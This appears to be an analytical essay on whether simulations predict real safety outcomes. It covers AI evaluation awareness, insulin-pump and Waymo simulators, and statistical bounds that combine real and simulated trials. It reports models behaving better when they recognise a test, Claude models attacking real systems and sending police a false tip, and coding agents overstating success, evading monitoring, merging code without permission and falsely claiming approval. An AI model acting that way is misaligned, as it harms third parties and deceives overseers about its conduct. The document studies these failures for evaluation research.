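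The simulation did better where the real rate had changed. Its forecast was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across the releases, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with an existing test, built from difficult prompts, on 13 changes of this size. The simulation got the direction right for 12 and the existing test for 7. That is useful evidence for ranking models, although a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change this much.

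The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly.

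Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues therefore updated ToolEmu's approach for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The model simulating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past replies from the same tools, and read-only network services. Another model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had it, which is close to chance. But the judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice differences it missed.

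### How often models recognise tests

Estimates of how often a model recognizes a test vary greatly with the method. Williams and colleagues used three methods on GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and, separately, for reasoning about how people would oversee or grade it.

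| Source of the records | Identified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

When asked, the model could identify nearly every conventional test, usually from obvious signs such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. It mentioned a test of alignment much less often while doing the task. The first column is therefore closer to what a model could detect, and the second to what it mentions without being asked.

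Models also seem to be recognizing tests more often. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports rates of 1 to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. More recent studies measure the model's internal activity, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. For every model, the classifier scored a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the models contain information that helps distinguish tests from deployment, but not that this information affects what they do.

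Anthropic's measure for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is meant to capture both. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity looked for cases where it treated a situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that they found this in 43% of audit records, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, a reader knows something about $q_{\text{test}}$ but cannot estimate $c_0 - c_1$.

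### How much behaviour changes

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but it cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less either way, but its advantage was 46 percentage points with the line and only 23 without it. A developer who tested only with the line would have ranked the models correctly but overestimated the improvement by a factor of two.

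peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers a single task. The model may also have recognised some runs without the line as tests, in which case its cheating rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

As a rough illustration, suppose recognising a test lowers a system's violation rate by the same 27 points. If the system recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real use for a test, the test understates the real rate by about 25 points. If it recognises only 27% of tests, the rate at which GPT-5.2 said it was being tested in the scheming tests, and almost never mistakes real use for a test, the error is about 7 points. If the recognition rates are as close as those for real use and simulated deployment, the error is less than a tenth of a point.

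Researchers have also directly altered models' recognition of tests. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is what one would expect if recognising tests had been restraining the model, though suppressing such features could also affect behaviour in other ways.

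When a system recognises a test, the results do not always overstate how well it behaves in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

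That may explain why a single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since the line was also a hint that the test was about behaviour. It also means developers cannot correct test results by adding a fixed safety margin, because the results can be too high or too low.

### Real systems treated as simulations

A system can also mistake real use for a test, which is why the formula includes $q_{\text{use}}$. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

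In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. An internal research model spent a long time checking its surroundings and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it later realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack.

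A mistaken belief about the setting explains at most part of why the models attacked real targets. Anthropic first suggested in July that the models believed the targets were simulated, but it now considers that explanation too simple. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

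These cases are hard to study in simulation. Anthropic rebuilt the scenario and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate may therefore be weak evidence of what they would do on a real network.

A later report from Anthropic, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), concerns a different problem. It groups the incidents by what Claude did: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and using link shorteners to evade a limit on its web tool. None of these categories depends on Claude mistaking a real website for a simulated one.

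In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages, and sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The incident is evidence of a badly limited test on a live website, not of a model that thought the police were fictional. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. This prevents such accidents but could make the tests easier to recognise.

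### What usage records and later measurement miss

Tests built from real conversations are the most promising way to make $q_{\text{test}}$ close to $q_{\text{use}}$, and Williams and colleagues have checked them against real outcomes. But these tests cover only situations that resemble past use. If a new model can control a bank account and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no examples of people using that ability. The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, and it simulated only one reply at a time.

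Simulations can also miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If people hold 100 million conversations with the model, about ten such failures would occur on average.

Companies usually cannot share private conversations, as OpenAI points out, so outside researchers generally cannot use this method with current records. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts using it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better in about 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model.

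Measuring systems after release avoids the need to imitate real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in a similar share. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. With this many sessions, the sampling margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points. But the sessions came from a public dataset and the research group's own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The rates also don't measure the damage that followed the misbehaviour.

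If we wait for real use to reveal harm, people will already have been exposed to it. Volkswagen's cars had been on sale for more than four years before the West Virginia researchers tested them on the road. A small initial release would limit the exposure but take longer to reveal rare harm.

A person or program also has to recognise the harm in the records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for incidents like the PyPI attack, but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true, as the model had.

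## Insulin control and driverless cars: simulators checked against real outcomes

Developers of automated insulin pumps and driverless cars tested their products in simulators, and researchers have since measured how such products affect people. Both fields therefore let us compare simulated safety with real outcomes. The insulin simulator underestimated the danger it was meant to measure, and its developers corrected it. The car simulations concern fatal crashes, but most of the real evidence so far comes from less serious ones.

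### Virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Patients replace it with injections or a pump. Too little insulin damages blood vessels and nerves over the years, while too much can quickly cause a seizure or loss of consciousness. An *artificial pancreas* measures glucose every few minutes and adjusts the pump using an algorithm called a controller. The controller is a policy, and its usual safety cost is the share of time glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

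The Universities of Virginia and Padova developed a simulator that estimates this cost without a patient. According to *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, it has four parts: a virtual patient, a glucose sensor with realistic errors, the controller and a pump. The virtual patient has two linked stores of glucose. $G_p$ is the amount in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and $G_t$ is the amount in slower tissues such as muscle:

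$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = P + R - U_1 - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t, \qquad \frac{dG_t}{dt} = -U_2 + k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t.$$

$P$ is the glucose the body produces, mostly in the liver, and $R$ is the glucose arriving from a meal. $U_1$ is the glucose that organs such as the brain use regardless of insulin, $U_2$ is the uptake that depends on insulin, and $E$ is the loss in urine. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how fast glucose moves between the stores. Insulin lowers $P$ and raises $U_2$. If a patient takes insulin for dinner and then skips the meal, $R$ stays at zero while the insulin keeps working, so glucose falls.

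Each virtual patient is a different set of values for the model's constants. As *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* explains, the developers drew these values from distributions that describe real patients, and created 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Simulating one patient for a day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so a developer can test a controller on all 300 in about ten minutes.

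### What the FDA accepted in 2008

In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these controllers, so developers could go from simulation to human trials. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the simulator as an accepted substitute for preclinical trials of some insulin products and glucose sensors too.

The simulator did not replace human trials. *Diabetes Technology* warns that a controller that performs well in simulation will not necessarily do so in patients. The review recommends simulation for testing extreme situations, checking that the controller is stable and ruling out poor designs. The FDA did not approve the first pump system that automatically raises and lowers background insulin until 2016, after a trial in people with diabetes.

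The FDA's decision was easier to justify because the simulator only had to be about as informative as an animal trial, which is an imperfect stand-in for a human one. Also, if an unsafe controller passed the simulated tests, the first people to use it would be trial participants under medical supervision.

Roberta Visentin and colleagues have since compared simulated glucose from the 2013 version of the simulator with clinical data. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that glucose over a simulated day in the 2017 version closely matched readings from patients' own monitors.

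Such a match is encouraging, but it does not establish that the simulator can be used to determine which of two controllers is safer. A simulator could reproduce the typical rise in blood sugar after breakfast and still be wrong about how much a more aggressive controller increases the time patients spend with low blood sugar. To test that, researchers would have to try both controllers on real patients and on matching virtual ones, then check whether the difference between the controllers is the same in both groups.

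### The low glucose that the first version missed

The 2008 version of the simulator underestimated low glucose, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. The developers corrected this in 2013, five years after the FDA's decision, by changing how insulin acts when glucose is below a threshold and adding glucagon, a hormone the body releases to raise low glucose. They also revised the settings for calculating doses.

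How much such an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose glucose is too low 1% of the time under one controller in simulation and 2% under another, but the real figures are 3% and 6%. The simulator ranks the controllers correctly, so a developer would choose the right one for a human trial. But anyone relying on the simulated 2% would wrongly conclude that the second controller meets the usual clinical target of less than 4%.

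The 2008 and 2013 versions also left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. A controller could look safe even if its doses were too large at the time of day when a real patient is most sensitive to insulin. The 2017 version added this variation and the early-morning rise in glucose that many patients have.

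Not every study uses the corrected version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial edition with 33 virtual patients and no daily variation, and acknowledges that this limits its results for multiple meals. The phrase "FDA-accepted simulator" can therefore refer to models that would give the same controller different safety costs.

Another gap is exercise, which can lower glucose for hours. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the simulator does not model it. In 2019, Resalat and colleagues used data from 20 patients to build a separate simulator that does. They checked it by creating a virtual twin of each patient and comparing how long the two spent in the target range. This is a more direct check than comparing population averages, but 20 patients are too few to show how the model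 handles unusual ones.

The FDA's acceptance also doesn't mean that a developer has chosen a good objective, as the reward-hacking experiments with a glucose simulator showed.

### Waymo's software in reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo runs a ride-hailing service with no driver in the car. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) studied how Waymo's software would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the service operates. All six authors worked at Waymo.

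They began with all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017 and could get the necessary records for 92. The software could replace only the driver of a car or other light vehicle, on a Waymo-mapped road with a speed limit of at most 45 miles per hour. This left 72 crashes with 91 drivers to replace, one at a time. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or why.

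Waymo's simulated car keeps to the speed limit, so when it replaces a speeding driver, it might reach the intersection later than the driver did and miss the other vehicle by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore timed its approach so that the two would still collide if neither reacted. The other road user never braked or swerved. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

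They called the road user who made the first unexpected move the initiator, and the one who had to react the responder.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators is less informative than it looks. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned in front of oncoming traffic, all of which Waymo designed its software not to do. The simulated sensors also performed at an average level, so the test could not reveal crashes caused by unusually poor sensing.

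The responder results are a harder test. The car avoided 32 crashes, and in 20 of them it needed no hard braking or sharp steering. The four crashes that became less severe all involved another vehicle turning left across the car's path. In one, the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%, but in another it fell only from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

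With 39 simulations, the 95% confidence interval for the share of crashes avoided is about 66% to 92%. That interval does not account for errors in the reconstructions. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they left out most of the surrounding traffic and that the car avoided some crashes only narrowly, so small changes could have altered the result.

### Crash rates on real roads

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and airbag-deployment crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less common, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

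A newer peer-reviewed study covers 127 million miles and also matches the human drivers by time of day and day of the week. The matching matters because Waymo drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as human drivers do, and human crash rates are several times higher after midnight. According to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same times and places. More than half of that difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

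Waymo ran both studies, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, has since done its own analysis. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' incident reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

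Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. They also note that the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Having fewer people to injure is a benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving. Even if all seven crashes with an unknown level of injury had injured somebody, Waymo's rate would be about 72% below the human rate for known injury crashes.

The estimated reduction depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in its data up to June 2026, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busier streets where its cars drive and adds an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, and their estimate covers a different period. The reduction is 90% with Waymo's method and about 76% with the other,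 so it is more certain that there is a benefit than how large it is.

### Whether the simulations predicted the crash record

The simulations and the crash record measure different things. Suppose a car meets dangerous situations of type $k$ at a rate of $\lambda_k$ per million miles, and each one leads to an injury crash with probability $p_k$. Its rate of injury crashes is then

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,p_k.$$

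Scanlon and colleagues placed the software in situations that had already killed someone and checked whether it crashed. This gives some evidence about $p_k$ for those situations, but it cannot measure how often the car would meet them. It also leaves out situations that only a driverless car would create. In 2023, for example, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise, which then dragged them along the road. Researchers working from crashes between human drivers would be unlikely to think of testing for that.

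A comparison by type of crash is still useful. Here are the simulated results for both roles together, alongside Waymo's own figures for injury crashes over 271 million real miles:

| Type of crash | Avoided in simulation | Real injury crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 96% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% fewer |
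| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 48% fewer |

The simulations correctly predicted that the software would reduce front-to-rear crashes less than any other type. But a traffic engineer could have predicted this without a simulator, since a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. A better test would be a prediction that experts disagreed about beforehand.

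The software avoided 84 of the 91 simulated crashes, or 92%. On real roads, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These figures are similar, but they cover different crash severities, cities and software versions. I think the similarity is at most mild support for the simulator.

Scanlon and colleagues simulated fatal crashes, and there is not yet enough real-world data to check their results. At the human rate Teoh and colleagues found, about six fatal crashes would be expected in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had three, the difference could easily be due to chance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and cites the 2021 simulations as evidence instead.

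### How regulators judge a simulator

Regulators assess a simulator for a specific use rather than for accuracy in general. The engineering society ASME published its V&V 40 standard for medical device models in 2018, and the FDA issued similar guidance in 2023. Both require a developer to begin with the *context of use*, a precise statement of what the model will do and which decision it will inform.

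The developer then assesses the *model risk*, which combines how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A higher risk requires stronger evidence for the model. This evidence includes checks that the software solves its equations correctly and comparisons with real measurements under conditions close to the intended use.

The insulin simulator has a fairly low model risk when a developer uses it to choose which of two controllers to study further. The risk is higher when it helps decide whether a controller is ready for a supervised human trial, and much higher if the developer wants to sell the controller without a trial. The equations are the same each time, but evidence good enough for the first decision may be far too weak for the last.

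The European Union has applied a similar idea to fully automated vehicles since 2022. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must show what its simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, and whether its software and data are sound. The manufacturer must also show that the simulator suits the particular assessment and that competent people run it.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They must also run credible tests, which can use simulation, test tracks and real roads, and must monitor their vehicles after deployment (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety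 framework for automated driving systems*).

These rules are not yet in force as a binding UN regulation. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries party to the relevant agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object, and the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027. The United States, where Waymo provides most of its rides, is not party to that agreement. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

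### What the two cases have in common

Both simulators had a limited purpose. The insulin simulator helped decide whether a controller was ready for supervised trials in people. Waymo's simulations covered one city's fatal crashes on mapped roads with moderate speed limits. Scanlon and colleagues wrote that such simulations could not by themselves establish that the car was safe.

The developers also understood much of what they were modelling. The body must use, store or excrete the glucose that enters the blood, and a braking car follows known laws of motion. When the insulin simulator underestimated low glucose, its developers could look for missing physiology and add it. Human behaviour is harder to model, as the studies of simulated traffic conflicts found. Scanlon and colleagues largely avoided that problem by giving the other driver a fixed path.

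Researchers could check both kinds of simulator against real measurements, but outcome data are much easier to collect for insulin control. A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so a two-week trial with 20 patients gives about 80,000. Readings from the same patient are not independent, but even a small trial can reveal a large error in the simulated time patients spend with low blood sugar. Waymo checked its simulated sensors against recordings from real ones, but it needed millions of miles of driving to measure injury rates.

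Perhaps most importantly, researchers kept measuring real outcomes after the simulators came into use. They found the insulin simulator's main safety error only because they kept checking it after the FDA had accepted it. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, but not how far the cars drive. Teoh and colleagues could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash, so it can cover every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers.

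Two successful examples can't prove that these conditions are enough, and other simulators may have met them and failed without attracting attention. Developers of household robots would also struggle to meet some of the conditions. Nobody records how many cups people break or toes they bruise per hour of housework, so even with a complete log of a robot's accidents, developers would have no human rate to compare it with.

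## Bounding real cost with a few real trials

A developer who cannot collect millions of miles of accident data can still run a limited number of real trials before releasing a robot. Statistical methods can combine these with simulated trials to put an upper limit on the real safety cost, and some of these limits stay valid however inaccurate the simulator is.

### Clean trials alone

Suppose a robot has the same chance $p$ of a violation in every run, independently of the other runs. It gets through $n$ runs without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, a developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The upper limit is therefore

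$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications so far. Drug companies and regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

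After ten clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 26% by the exact formula. The approximation gives 30%, but Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for more than 30 trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. At six minutes per run, as in the LoCoBot experiment, one robot would need about 34 years.

The robot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were one violation in two million runs, it would complete three million runs without a violation only 22% of the time. A single violation raises the upper bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would then need about 4.7 million runs in total.

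The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the average cost if a run's cost has a maximum. If no run can cost more than 100, ten clean runs show only that the average is below 26. Lowering that limit below 5 takes 59 clean runs.

### Pairing real runs with simulated ones

With only a few real runs, a robot's average cost depends heavily on which scenes the developer happened to test. Simulation can correct for some of that luck. Suppose a robot averages 3.0 violations over 20 real runs. In simulation, it averages 2.0 in the same 20 scenes but 2.5 over thousands of other scenes chosen in the same way. The 20 scenes were probably easier than usual, so 3.0 is probably too low.

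Let $F$ be the real cost in a scene and $G$ the simulated cost. The developer has $n$ scenes with both and $k$ extra scenes with only $G$, and estimates the average real cost as

$$\hat\mu = \bar F + \beta\,\big(\bar G_{\text{extra}} - \bar G_{\text{paired}}\big).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how far to trust the correction. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate in the example rises to 3.5.

If simulation is unlimited, $\bar G_{\text{extra}}$ has no sampling error, and all the uncertainty comes from the $n$ paired scenes. Write $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_G$ for the standard deviations of the real and simulated costs, and $\rho$ for their correlation. Then

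$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_F^2 - 2\beta\rho\,\sigma_F\sigma_G + \beta^2\sigma_G^2\right).$$

This is smallest at $\beta = \rho\,\sigma_F/\sigma_G$, where it equals

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2).$$

The real average alone has a variance of $\sigma_F^2/n$, so pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance factor | Width of the confidence interval | Paired runs as informative as 100 real runs alone |
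|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 87% | 75 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 44% | 19 |

When the number of simulated runs is limited, the factor is $1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2$, where $n$ is the number of paired runs, $k$ is the number of extra simulated runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real cost. With a correlation of 0.9 and 20 paired runs, the factor is 0.60 with 20 extra simulated runs and 0.26 with 200.

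This correlation is across scenes under one policy, while the sim-to-real correlation coefficient is across policies. This is enough here because the real runs already measure the new policy, and the simulator only has to identify which scenes are harder.

### Why a bad simulator costs precision and not validity

If a simulator understates every cost by 1, both simulated averages fall by 1 and the correction stays the same. The two averages have the same expected value if the developer draws the paired and extra scenes in the same way. The correction then averages zero for any $\beta$ fixed in advance, so $\hat\mu$ is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is. If simulated and real costs are barely correlated, the best $\beta$ is near zero and $\hat\mu$ is close to the plain average of the real runs.

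Some methods fix $\beta$ at 1. If the real and simulated costs have equal variance, the variance factor is then $2(1-\rho)$, so the method leaves the variance unchanged at a correlation of 0.5 and doubles it at zero. Below 0.5, the interval gets wider but can still be valid.

The paired scenes and the extra scenes must be drawn in the same way. If the paired scenes come from tidy homes and the extra ones from cluttered homes, the correction also depends on how accurately the simulator models clutter, and an inaccurate simulator can bias the result.

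### Savings on cars and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairing on a self-driving car and a four-legged robot, using the best weight estimated from the data. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues) tested a version with $\beta = 1$ on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box.

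| Test | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 138 paired drives matched 807 real drives alone |
| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 0.07 | Variance fell by 0.3% |
| Arm, policy trained on one object | 0.72 | Saved over 25% of real trials |
| Arm, π0 policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Saved over 20% of real trials |
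| Arm, π0 policy, three starting positions | About −0.05 | Saved nothing |

The car's simulator reconstructed scenes from recordings of real drives, which helps explain the very high correlation. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.995 would have cut the variance by 99%. The actual cut was 83%, because Luo and colleagues had only 781 extra simulated scenes.

Distance to the nearest vehicle is only a loose proxy for crashes, and closer calls may be harder to predict. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues used a driving simulation in which other cars follow fixed paths to predict the results of one in which they react, which takes more compute. The correlation was about 0.43 for how often the time to collision fell below one second at intersections. With that correlation, even unlimited runs of the fixed-path simulation would cut the variance by only 18%.

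When the correlation is low, a developer can train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and other facts about the scene. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues also gave the model the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But training used 50 of the 200 paired runs, so the variance fell by only about 6%, as much as 13 more real runs would have achieved. They report a benefit equivalent to 38% more real runs, a figure that appears not to account for the 50 runs used in training.

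The last two rows of the table show that a correlation can depend on a single starting position. The π0 policy did worse from one of the four positions, both in simulation and on hardware. When Badithela and colleagues left that position out, the correlation disappeared. The simulation results correctly predicted which position was hard, but not which of the remaining trials would go well.

Savings of 20 to 25% are below the 52% that the formula gives for a correlation of 0.72 with the best weight and unlimited simulation. Part of the difference arises because Badithela and colleagues' method gives a stronger guarantee. It is valid for any number of trials, as long as the score has a known range. Luo and colleagues calculate the *Sim2Val* interval from a variance estimated with the same small sample, so the interval is too narrow if that estimate is too low. When Badithela and colleagues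 tried *Sim2Val* on simulated data, its intervals sometimes became less reliable as they added more simulations.

Badithela and colleagues' guarantee holds only approximately on hardware. The proof requires the real and simulated objects to come from the same source, but the real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulations used up to about 2,100 objects from online libraries. The team removed library objects with no real counterpart, but this did not meet the proof's requirement.

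### Evaluation as betting

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) uses simulators without pairing scenes. The method keeps a running estimate of the robot's average score. Before each real trial, a collection of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below this estimate, and the method places an imaginary bet between 0 and 1. The bet is larger when the simulators' average is far from the running estimate and smaller when their results vary widely. After the trial, simulators that predicted well count for more. The final estimate is an average of the real results, weighted by the bets.

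The imaginary winnings indicate whether the simulators are useful. If their predictions have no value, a starting stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of growing to 20 by the end of the test.

The real test used a small arm that moved a bucket 102 mm to a target. The researchers ran 119 trials to measure the average placement error, then checked how closely each method could estimate it from 30 trials. Most of the simulator collections gave more accurate estimates than a plain average, even though they were sets of simple probability distributions that did not model the arm. A collection that the researchers had deliberately skewed towards low values did not help.

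They report accuracy, not the number of real trials saved, so the result is hard to compare with the savings from pairing. The 90 sets of 30 trials overlapped heavily, and the "true" average came from the same 119 trials. A version of the method that was given the true average and variance did best, but nobody has those values before testing.

Independent trials of one policy are all equally informative, so unequal weights cannot help by themselves. The benefit comes from the simulators' prediction of the average cost. When the running estimate is close to that prediction, the bets are small and the estimate hardly moves. In effect, the method pulls the estimate towards the prediction. This helps if the simulators are roughly right, but a bad simulator can bias the estimate, which it cannot do to a paired estimate.

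The method also gives a single number, with no upper limit on the true average. Chen and Weng (2026) address this in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* by betting against possible values of that average, which produces an interval. In their version, the simulators affect how quickly the interval narrows but not whether it is valid.

### A limit that holds whenever testing stops

Betting against a possible value works as follows. Scale each run's cost to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1. To test whether the average could be as high as $m$, start with a capital of 1 and bet that it is lower. After each run, multiply the capital by

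$$1 + \lambda\,(m - Y),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. If the average really is $m$, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A developer whose capital reaches 20 can therefore reject $m$ at 95% confidence.

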